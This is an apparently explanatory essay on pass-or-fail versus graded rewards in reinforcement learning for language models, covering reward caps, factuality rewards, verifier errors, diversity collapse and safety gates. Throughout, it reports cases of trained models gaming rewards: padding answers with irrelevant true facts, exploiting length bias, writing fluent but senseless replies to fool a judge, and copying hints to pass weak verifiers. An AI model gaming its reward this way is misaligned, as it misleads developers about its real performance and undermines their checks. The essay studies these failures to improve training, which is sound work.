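A cap on reward rules out the worst case in the theory of catastrophic Goodhart, where a policy gains unlimited reward from a few outputs with enormous reward errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, outputs that the policy produces 1 per cent of the time can contribute at most 0.01 to its average reward.

The ceiling also limits how far a single overrated answer can outrank a good one. Suppose a good answer scores 2 points above the reference answer. Under PAR, an overrated answer can earn at most 0.12 more than the good one. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the overrated answer against the good one by at most 3.3, compared with at most 3.6 under the log-sigmoid. With β at 0.01, the maximum factors are about 150,000 and 325,000. A smooth curve never becomes flat, so with a weak enough penalty, the policy again concentrates on the highest-scoring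 answers. Clipping gives every answer above the maximum exactly the same reward, so changing β doesn't affect the odds between them.

The curve also helps only if the flawed answer's score falls on its flat part. The four Moon scores span 1.3 points, and the sigmoid is nearly straight over that range. With B as the reference answer and β set to 0.025 to make up for the sigmoid's gentler slope, D receives 83 per cent of the probability, compared with 85 per cent under the plain score with β at 0.1. Clipping the scores at 0.9 brings D down to 2.8 per cent, as in the filtered model, because A, B and D then have the same score. But to choose 0.9, the developer has to know where good answers begin on the reward model's scale, which a cutoff also requires.

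GRPO can partly undo a ceiling because it divides rewards by their spread within the group. In a group of four with scores of −2, 4, 4 and 8 relative to the reference answer, the plain scores give the top answer an advantage of 1.26 and the two answers that score 4 an advantage of 0.14 each. With the sigmoid, the top answer gets 0.61 and the others 0.56, so the extra 4 points hardly matter. But in a group of two with scores of 4 and 8, the sigmoid rewards are 0.98 and 0.9997, and GRPO turns these into advantages of −1 and +1. As the policy improves, more groups will contain only high-scoring answers, so the ceiling becomes less effective when the developer needs it most. Clipping avoids this problem because answers above the cap get the same reward, and a group with tied rewards produces no update.

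### A test on factual accuracy

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) make the closest direct comparison of the two shapes in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B to make fewer false statements, using real user prompts that call for facts. Their reward, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and passages from the web, and 0 if it finds any. The main alternative, VeriScore, splits an answer into separate claims and rewards the share that the passages support.

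The researchers used GRPO with a KL penalty for both rewards. They also tried having a language model rate general quality from 0 to 10. All figures in the table are percentages. The long-answer column gives the share of claims that were false or unsupported, and the short-answer column gives the share of questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model compares answers to general requests.

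| Model and reward | Long answers: false claims | Short answers: wrong | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Quality rating | 68.1 | 67.2 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
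| VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

On long answers, the two factual rewards brought similar improvements for the larger model. They differed more clearly in their effect on AlpacaEval scores. With VeriScore, the larger model's score fell by 22.8 per cent and the smaller model's by 8 per cent. With Binary RAR, the larger model's score fell by about 1.4 per cent and the smaller model's rose slightly. Much of Binary RAR's advantage on short questions comes from "I don't know", which it rewards as fully as a correct answer.

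Chen and colleagues found that models exploited VeriScore by adding facts that were true but irrelevant and by replacing informative details with general statements that were trivially true. Both raise the share of supported claims. The model trained with Binary RAR seems to have deleted mainly false claims. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

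The comparison changes more than the shape of the reward. VeriScore counts a claim against the answer if the passages don't support it, even if they don't mention it, whereas Binary RAR penalises only contradictions. VeriScore also depends on a separate step that extracts the claims. Three further experiments help to separate these differences:

- Giving a reward of 1 when VeriScore exceeded 0.5 still reduced general quality, because the result remained sensitive to style.
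- Rewarding the share of claims that the passages did not contradict led the model to write true but less relevant statements.
- Asking the Binary RAR checker for a rating from 0 to 10 allowed the model to exploit the checker's taste for certain styles.

The last experiment is the best evidence for a pass-or-fail reward, since the checker stayed the same. The first experiment shows that a cutoff does not prevent over-optimisation with every scorer. Its standard was also much more lenient than Binary RAR's, since an answer could pass with almost half of its claims unsupported, while Binary RAR fails an answer for one contradiction.

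An all-or-nothing standard gives the model an incentive to write less. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, an answer with ten claims passes 60 per cent of the time and one with thirty passes only 21 per cent of the time. When the researchers tested different values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers at 0.001 but not at 0.003. The pass-or-fail reward therefore needed the KL penalty to prevent this form of reward hacking, although the main run with the larger model used a β of 0.001 without losing much on AlpacaEval.

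The researchers stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10 per cent. This rule protects quality but makes the results harder to interpret. The AlpacaEval score of the larger model trained with VeriScore had fallen by much more than that, so one reward may have been optimised further than the other when training stopped. A comparison at equal KL divergence, or at an equal reduction in false claims, would show more clearly how much of the difference comes from the shape of the reward.

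### A re-test finds little difference

In *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues used both rewards as baselines for their own method. Their main results cover four models and five sets of prompts for long answers. Their measure combines precision (the share of claims that the evidence supports) with the number of supported claims relative to the number expected for that kind of question, so an answer that makes very few claims cannot score well.

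| Model | Before training | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points on average, and neither had much effect on the two models from the original study. The different measure does not easily explain the small effect. In the original study, Binary RAR cut the number of claims in a biography by more than half while preserving almost all the correct ones. That would roughly double precision, so the combined score should have risen clearly. In the re-test, Qwen3-8B's score on biographies rose only from 39.9 to 40.1.

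Luo and colleagues may have tuned the baselines less than their own method, and differences in training data or stopping points could also have affected the results. The measure is closely related to the VeriScore reward, so it may favour models trained on that reward. Even so, a second group's experiment did not reproduce the large advantage of Binary RAR, though it did not measure the loss of general quality that made VeriScore look worst in the first experiment.

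The paper's own method trains the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score to 69.1, and a further stage of training raised it to 70.6. The method also uses a cutoff, but applies it to single steps, so one false claim doesn't make the rest of the answer count as wrong. For the Qwen models, applying the cutoff to single steps seems to have mattered much more than whether the reward for the whole answer was pass-or-fail or graded.

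### Passing and failing in conversation

Factual claims suit a cutoff well because evidence can contradict them. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested pass-or-fail rewards on emotional conversation, where no such evidence exists, while training a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot at NatureSelect. One of their reward models, WorldPM-72B, returned a single score. After further training on their preference data, it ordered 98 per cent of test pairs correctly.

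The reward model's accuracy did not prevent reward hacking. The better answers in the preference data were usually longer, and the reward model had learned to overvalue length. With the plain score as the reward, hacking began after about 3,000 training samples, and the policy's answers grew until they reached the maximum length.

The researchers then fixed a good reference answer for each prompt and rewarded the estimated probability that the policy's answer was better. For a Bradley–Terry model, this is PAR with one reference answer. This delayed hacking until about 4,000 samples. Replacing the probability with a yes-or-no judgement of whether the policy's answer was better delayed it further. The evidence for this last effect is training curves for one reward model on one task, which support its direction but give little information about its size. Zhang and colleagues report that the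 reference answer did not eliminate hacking.

In another part of the same project, a pass-or-fail reward failed completely. The developers trained a judge to decide whether a reply sounded like a person or a machine, and the policy received a reward of 1 when the judge chose "person". One version of the judge was given only the reply. It was right on 90.8 per cent of ordinary test cases and 90.6 per cent of difficult ones, which included odd replies that earlier judges had misclassified. But during training, the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in the conversation.

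A second version of the judge was also given the preceding conversation. It was slightly less accurate on the ordinary cases, at 89.5 per cent, and much less accurate on the difficult ones, at 31.3 per cent, but it was the only version that worked in training. The first judge could not detect an irrelevant reply, and neither a cutoff nor a cap could have supplied the conversation it lacked. Its high accuracy on the test cases did not reveal this problem.

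### When a wrong answer passes

Under a 0-or-1 reward, an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a correct one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. The average reward then depends only on the total share of accepted answers, so replacing rejected answers with hacks raises it as much as replacing them with correct answers.

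The best policy under a KL penalty would leave the ratio of hacks to correct answers as it was in the reference model. But training adjusts a network's parameters step by step, and each adjustment affects many outputs at once. For training without a KL penalty, the study derives how quickly the ratio changes:

growth rate of ln( hacks / correct ) = p · (1 − p) · [ leakage + q · d² ]

p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q is now the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The distance d measures the difference between the parameter changes that favour hacks and those that favour correct answers. *Leakage* can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers.

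The simplest example has three answers, one correct, one a hack and one rejected, each with its own parameter. The leakage is then −1 and d² is 2, so the bracket becomes 2q − 1. The ratio of hacks to correct answers rises if hacks make up more than half of the accepted answers and falls if they make up less than half, because training reinforces an answer more strongly the more often the policy produces it. In a neural network, the leakage can be positive, and the ratio can then rise even when hacks are rare at the start.

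A small simulation showed three possible outcomes. When hacks made up a tenth of accepted answers at the start, both the reward and the share of correct answers rose. At three-tenths, correctness rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. At one half, correctness fell throughout. The middle case resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed with graded scores, although the reward here has only two values.

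Moya and colleagues also tested a half-billion-parameter language model on replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30 per cent correct examples, 30 per cent hacks and 40 per cent failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

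If the model began with roughly the same mixture as its examples, the filtered model's hack rate and the quantilizer's limit would both have been about 50 per cent. The trained model's hack rate was 97 per cent. The limit is still mathematically valid, but training ended far from the policy it describes. This was a small model on a task designed to encourage copying, so the experiment shows that such a collapse can happen, but not how often.

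Similar failures occur in less artificial tasks. Moya and colleagues describe work by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often skipped the rule and listed each example's label instead, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only whether the labels were correct. Moya and colleagues also cite evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen hacks that a model learned during earlier fine-tuning.

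In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) draws a related conclusion from training runs on one or a few graphics processors. A program can calculate a reward reliably even when the reward does not measure what the developer wants. In code, weak tests may accept a program that works only on the tested cases. In web tasks, a model can collect rewards for filling in fields without submitting the form. Verma rates final-answer checks in mathematics as much safer, though a badly written parser or a length limit can make correct answers fail the check.

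Graded rewards from programs are no safer by default. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent received a weighted sum of points for correct answers, use of sources and efficient searching. Its training reward rose to about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. He still recommends graded rewards for many tasks, because a model that never passes learns nothing from a 0-or-1 reward. He considers pass-or-fail suitable when the task has only two outcomes and the model already succeeds some of the time. He prefers graded rewards that measure the goal itself, such as how closely a box drawn by the model overlaps the right part of an image. These recommendations come from one developer's small-scale runs, but they point to a real drawback of withholding partial credit.

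### Errors within the cutoff and across it

A cutoff limits the effect of errors in the size of a score. Once an answer passes, it makes no difference whether the scorer gives it 1.5 or 1,500. The cutoff also removes the effects of the scorer's arbitrary preferences among passing answers. It can limit the harm from rare errors that let bad answers pass, but only if most passing answers are good and training keeps the relative probabilities of passing answers roughly unchanged.

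With a 0-or-1 reward, even a small scoring error changes an answer's reward by a full point if it moves the answer across the cutoff. Suppose the scorer gives the short correct answer B a score of 0.79 instead of 0.9, just below the cutoff of 0.8. With β at 0.1, this error divides B's odds relative to A by about 3 if the score is the reward, and by about 22,000 if the reward is 0 or 1. In the second case, B practically disappears, and D's share rises from 2.8 to 4.8 per cent because fewer good answers pass alongside it.

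The verifier's records cannot show how many passing answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are hacks. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so the complete training record is the same, and no monitor that relies on it can tell them apart. A KL penalty does not solve the problem, since it contains no information about correctness either. The same reasoning applies to a graded score.

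Developers therefore need separate checks, or *audits*, on answers that passed. When an audit found a hack in the digit experiment, the researchers lowered the hack's probability, leaving out the part of the correction that would have slowed the rise in total acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter. Those audits were always right, which is harder to achieve when people judge long answers or complicated programs.

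A developer can check whether a cutoff is working by auditing a random sample of the answers that pass. If 300 such answers contain no errors, the error rate among all passing answers is probably below 1 per cent. But that estimate applies only to the policy at the time of the audit. In the digit experiment, hacks rose from about half of the accepted answers to nearly all of them in 20 rounds, so a single audit before training would not have detected the rise.

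## Do threshold rewards keep outputs diverse?

A policy trained with a cutoff gets the same reward for every passing answer, which gives some reason to expect its outputs to stay varied. The danger is *mode collapse*, in which a policy converges on one or a few outputs although many would be equally good. Variety matters to a writer who asks for ten story ideas, a chemist who needs several candidate molecules, and a developer who runs a model many times on a hard problem. It also matters during training, because a policy that no longer produces varied answers is unlikely to find better ones.

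In theory, ranking should reduce variety drastically. The two good answers about the Moon differ in score by only 0.1, but when β is 0.001, the formula for the best policy gives B almost no probability, even if the gap only reflects how annotators broke ties.

The concern predates verifier rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) as evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality at the cost of diversity. Their own experiment shows a milder effect. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, with GRPO, using a reward model's graded score. A measure of how much its answers differ in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed (4.01 to 3.96), and the variety of word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The formula describes a policy that has reached its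 optimum, which this one had probably not come close to doing.

### Popular answers become more popular

A 0-or-1 reward removes the gap between A and B. But without a KL penalty, a policy earns no extra reward for keeping both, so whether it does depends on the path training takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive that path for a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per output. When training maximises the average reward, the odds between any two outputs change according to

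growth rate of ln( p(A) / p(B) ) = p(A) · a(A) − p(B) · a(B)

Here p is an output's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. If both outputs pass, each has an advantage of 1 minus the pass rate, so

growth rate of ln( p(A) / p(B) ) = [ p(A) − p(B) ] · (1 − pass rate)

The more common answer therefore becomes even more common relative to the rarer one, although both earn the same reward. Common hacks can displace correct answers for the same reason.

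In the Moon example, when the pass rate reaches 99 per cent, A has 70 per cent of the probability, B has 28 per cent and D has 0.8 per cent. The filtered model would give them 56, 42 and 2.8 per cent. When the pass rate reaches 99.9 per cent, A's share rises to 84 per cent.

When rewards are equal, collapse under this objective is inevitable only in a weak sense, though Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable even then. The drift slows as failures become rare, so a run that stops early can keep much of its variety. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model, though only weakly when β is very small.

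### When the policy cannot match the filtered model

A KL penalty favours the filtered model over every other policy that always passes, but a real policy may be unable to match it, a problem Dymetman calls *misspecification*. A language model can give the same passing answer every time by learning one next token at each step, but to reproduce the filtered model it has to get the next-token probabilities right wherever answers diverge, including at early choices that affect whether the answer passes much later.

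If the policy cannot match the filtered model, a small β favours reliable answers over varied ones. With β at 0.01, raising the pass rate from 93 to 98 per cent offsets up to 5 units of extra divergence. A policy that has narrowed to a few reliable answers can therefore score higher than a varied policy that fails slightly more often.

Dymetman demonstrates this with outputs of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. An output passes if its first and last digits match, so 9 of the 27 possible outputs pass. The reference model produces a passing output about 35 per cent of the time. The policy must choose the last digit based only on the middle digit, which makes it harder to match the first. The example is small enough to calculate every probability exactly.

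The table shows the policies trained at different values of β. The middle column converts each policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, into the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy. For the filtered model, this number is about 7.4.

| β | Effective number of outputs | Most probable outputs |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
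| 0.1 | 1.2 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 000 (99.6%) |

At β = 0.2, the policy mostly repeats its first digit, which is an easy way to pass without remembering that digit. At lower values of β, it almost always writes 000. Eight randomly generated reference models showed the same pattern. At β = 0.02, their policies passed 99.6 per cent of the time on average but had lost nearly all their variety.

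Because of the handicap, the policy cannot keep all nine passing outputs. If it always passes, each middle digit must lead to a single last digit, so it can follow only one first digit. That allows at most three outputs, one for each middle digit.

But the handicap does not explain the further fall from three outputs to one. A policy that gives 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions also always passes, and it diverges less from the reference model than a policy that gives only 000. It therefore scores higher on the objective at every β, but gradient ascent did not find it. Dymetman saw a similar failure after removing the handicap. The policy could then match the filtered model exactly, yet it still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a policy already trained with a larger β greatly reduced the collapse, so lowering β in stages may help.

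The experiment also shows that a policy with more varied outputs can pass less often. Among the handicapped policies, the one that best covers the filtered model's outputs passes only 39 per cent of the time, barely more than the reference model. Few developers would choose it over a policy that always passes. Large language models are far more flexible than this toy policy, and Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

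### Many attempts at a hard problem

Most evidence from full-size models uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves an easy problem 20 per cent of the time and a hard one 1 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate on the easy problem to 90 per cent and lowers its rate on the hard one to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent, because the model no longer solves the hard problem even occasionally.

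In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
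| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Three other training algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the untrained model's pass@256, apparently at step 150. Pass@256 therefore depends on the algorithm and the length of training, even when the reward has the same shape.

The researchers also compared which problems each model could solve at least once. In one comparison on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the untrained model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Making the trained model's sampling more random, so that its entropy matched the untrained model's, did not close the gap in pass@k. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.001 made pass@128 much lower.

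The best policy under a 0-or-1 reward with a KL penalty would not show this decline. It passes more often than the reference model on every prompt that the reference model sometimes solves, so pass@k should rise for every k. In a neural network, however, an update that helps with one problem changes the answers to others. Pass@k is also an indirect measure of variety. A policy that gives the same correct answer every time has a perfect pass@k, and a policy with a low pass@k may produce many different wrong answers.

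Other researchers dispute what the decline means. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that with many attempts at a problem with a numerical answer, a model can get it right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. The paper proposes a measure called Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the attempts are correct.

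*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reproduces the original pattern, then counts a success only when the reasoning is also correct. Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning had inflated the untrained model's score. Even by this stricter measure, training did not improve performance on Minerva, one of the five mathematics tests.

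Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole trend. Yue and colleagues found the same trend in programming, where a guess rarely passes all the tests. They also read the solutions to AIME problems that the models solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The untrained model produced at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model did so for four of six. These samples are too small to measure the effect of guessing, but they show that some of the rare successes were not guesses.

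In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute diversity collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of problems, with eight attempts at each problem per epoch. Between the fifth and last epochs, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Over the full run, the share of training weight on problems solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16 to 64 per cent.

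Chen and colleagues argue that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100 per cent, so further training on the problem cannot raise it. This is too strong for the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem 0.5 per cent of the time, about one in 25 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, but pass@256 is only 72 per cent. Their experiment is more convincing. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the untrained model's level. In ordinary training, the model also became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before, so the overall decline can hide real gains.

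The size of the decline also varies. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary verifier training lowered pass@256 by an average of only 0.5 percentage points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they measured which problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The reward was still pass-or-fail, so the gain came from the other changes. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k well above the untrained model's. A model can still learn to solve new problems with pass-or-fail rewards, but they provide little help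 when none of its attempts succeeds.

### Larger rewards for rarer answers

A developer who wants all good answers to appear equally often can compensate for the reference model's preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA). They choose a cutoff τ and, among the outputs that reach it, take the one most probable under the reference model as the anchor, z. Outputs below the cutoff keep their reward. Every output y that reaches it receives

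R_new(y) = R(z) + β · [ ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) ]

To see what this does, we can put the new reward into the formula for the best policy. The weight of a passing output becomes

π_ref(y) · exp( R_new(y)/β ) = π_ref(z) · exp( R(z)/β )

The output y no longer appears on the right-hand side, so every passing output has the same weight as the anchor. In the Moon example with a 0-or-1 reward and β at 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B is rarer, so its reward rises to 1 + 0.1 · ln(0.40/0.30), or about 1.03. This bonus makes the two answers equally likely under the best policy.

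In the clearest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs that learned the task settled on a single number, usually 1, which the reference model already favoured. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers about equally often. The best policy would have produced 1 more often than 2, so chance events early in training probably explain why some ordinary runs settled on 2.

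MARA's results on harder tasks are more mixed, though GX-Chen and colleagues describe it on the project's web page as improving diversity with no loss in quality. For chat, they set the cutoff at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch and compared MARA with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.88 with RLOO, 4.14 with MARA, and 4.62 with a version of MARA that calculates the KL penalty in the opposite direction. Only the increase to 4.62 is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Scores from a reward model not used in training also improved, from 1.28 with RLOO to 1.45 and 1.60 with the two versions of MARA. But answers differed no more in meaning than under RLOO, and less than before training.

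In drug discovery, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established method for training models that generate molecules. They counted the unique molecules with a reward above a threshold, given a fixed number of evaluations. On one task, MARA raised the average count from 6,569 to 6,834 at a threshold of 0.80 and from 1,614 to 1,796 at 0.85, though the second difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The molecules were not more diverse, however. At the 0.80 threshold, a measure of how many structurally different groups they covered fell from 67 to 59.

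**Inverse probability scaling** corrects for the policy's own habits instead of the reference model's. Sinha and colleagues divide an output's reward by its current probability, which they estimate from its frequency in the group:

r_new(y) = r(y) / max( frequency of y in the group, ε )

The constant ε keeps the reward of a very rare output from becoming very large. Suppose a group of eight contains A five times, B twice and C once. Each A now receives 1.6, each B receives 4, and C receives 0. The group mean is 2, so GRPO gives A an advantage of −0.32 and B an advantage of 1.58. Training makes A less likely even though it passed, because B is less common and so receives a higher reward.

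Without a KL penalty, this process can settle on a policy that gives each output a probability proportional to its reward. With a 0-or-1 reward, all passing outputs are then equally likely and failing ones have zero probability. The method suits graded scores less well. With the scores in the Moon example, the policy would still give the poor answer C about 6 per cent of the time, and D, the long answer that exploits the scorer, 42 per cent of the time.

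The reported gains are large. On HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each question has a known set of valid answers, the share of those answers that the trained model produced rose from 16 to 44 per cent for causal graphs, from 32 to 90 per cent for three-dimensional structures and from 10 to 61 per cent for Boolean rules. On a molecule task like the one above, the number of good molecules rose from 5,695 to 7,371 at a threshold of 0.80. However, the results depend on the settings. For causal graphs, the share ranged from 18 to 44 per cent across group sizes and values of ε, and the 44 per cent reported above comes from the best combination.

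The method also works only if some outputs repeat. If all eight outputs in a group are different, each has a frequency of one eighth, every reward grows by the same factor, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that factor. Two essays rarely match word for word, so a developer would first have to decide which essays count as the same answer. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their frequency estimates become unreliable when there are very many possible outcomes.

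Developers can also increase variety by how they choose the training data. GX-Chen and colleagues mention Diverse Preference Optimization, which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, as an example.

### Training towards the filtered model

A more modest goal is to keep the passing answers in the reference model's proportions. One could then train the policy to match the filtered model directly, but the usual divergence, KL(π ‖ filtered), cannot measure its progress. The filtered model gives failing outputs a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite for any policy that can produce one. That includes almost every language model, because almost all of them give every output some tiny probability.

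The opposite direction, KL( filtered ‖ π ), is an average over passing outputs, so it stays finite. It penalises a policy for neglecting answers that the filtered model would give. Suppose a policy for the Moon question always passes but gives A 98 per cent of the time, and B and D 1 per cent each. Its divergence is 1.27, whereas the untrained reference model, which fails 28 per cent of the time, has a divergence of 0.33. The policy's neglect of B is therefore worse by this measure than the reference model's failures.

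Developers can approximately minimise this divergence through rejection sampling, in which they sample from the reference model, keep the outputs that pass and fine-tune on them. This takes more samples when the pass rate is low. A model that passes once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand samples for each training example.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of divergences that lies between the two directions of KL divergence. A parameter α sets how strongly training favours covering the passing answers over a high pass rate. According to Dymetman, one of the paper's authors, values of α that bring the divergence closer to KL( filtered ‖ π ) gave more diversity, and there was a trade-off between precision and coverage across the models. He also describes work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which replacing the usual KL divergence improved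 both pass@1 and pass@k, so the trade-off is not equally strict in every experiment. But changing the divergence does not make a limited policy more capable, as the toy policy with a pass rate of 39 per cent illustrates.

### Rare answers that should not have passed

Methods that make all passing answers equally likely can amplify rare answers that pass because of a flaw in the scorer. This risk follows from the methods' formulas, but the two papers behind them do not examine it. In the Moon example, D passes because of such a flaw but makes up only 2.8 per cent of the filtered model's outputs. Under MARA with a 0-or-1 reward and β at 0.1, D receives a reward of 1.30, more than either good answer, because it is rarer. The best policy then produces A, B and D one third of the time each. Inverse probability scaling without a KL penalty leads to the same proportions.

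The share of good answers falls from 97 per cent under the ordinary 0-or-1 reward to 67 per cent, below the untrained model's 70 per cent. D becomes almost 17 times as probable as under the reference model. The filtered model, as a quantilizer, could have made it at most 1.4 times as probable.

MARA makes accepted answers equally likely, so the number of different flawed answers that get accepted matters more than how often the reference model gives them. If a verifier accepts ten correct answers and ninety rare tricks, the trained model produces a trick nine times in ten. Long answers make this worse, because each additional word lowers an answer's probability under the reference model and so raises its MARA reward. The problem could not appear in the 1-or-2 task or HypoSpace, because their checkers define exactly which answers are valid.

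Equal probabilities are therefore a reasonable aim when the verifier is reliable and rare answers are valuable, as in a search for mathematical constructions that a program can check completely. When the reward model is fallible, the reference model's low probability for an odd answer may be the only protection if the reward model wrongly accepts it. Training towards the filtered model preserves that protection, but it also keeps unusual good answers rare.

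## Should safety and honesty be scored against a cutoff?

Many qualities of an answer can make up for one another. For example, a reader may accept a longer answer if it is clearer. But if a developer requires answers to be harmless, no amount of helpfulness should make up for harm.

Suppose a user asks how burglars open door locks. One answer, the overview, explains which locks are weak and how to choose a better one. The other, the manual, gives step-by-step instructions for opening a lock. The scores are invented.

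| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness − harm | Helpfulness − 2 × harm | Harm at most 1? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Overview | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| Manual | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | no |

If the developer subtracts harm from helpfulness, the manual ranks first by one point. Counting harm twice reverses the order, but the manual would rank first again if its helpfulness were 12. A limit of 1 on harm excludes the manual however helpful it is.

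A weighted sum of helpfulness and harm scores can act like a cutoff on harm if helpfulness has a maximum. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and harm is scored in whole points, subtracting more than 10 for each point of harm ranks every harmless answer above every harmful one. But a one-point error in the harm score then outweighs any difference in helpfulness. Summing log-sigmoid rewards, which works like a logical "and", is a milder way to stop one quality from making up for another.

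### Llama 2's safety gate

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early design from Meta with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The developers tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. The policy's reward was the safety score on those prompts, and on any other prompt when the safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. The developers then rescaled the result to balance it against the KL penalty.

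On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers. If the same held in training, nearly half of the unsafe answers to untagged prompts would have received an ordinary helpfulness reward. Much of the safety training therefore depended on the tags.

The gate also doesn't enforce a true requirement, because it switches between two scores that may not be comparable. Suppose the manual has a safety score of 0.14, while a refusal has a safety score of 0.95 and a helpfulness score of 0.05. On an untagged prompt, the reward is 0.14 for the manual and 0.05 for the refusal, so the answer that fails the safety check gets the higher reward. On a tagged prompt, the refusal gets 0.95, but a safe answer gets no credit for being useful.

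### A limit on average cost

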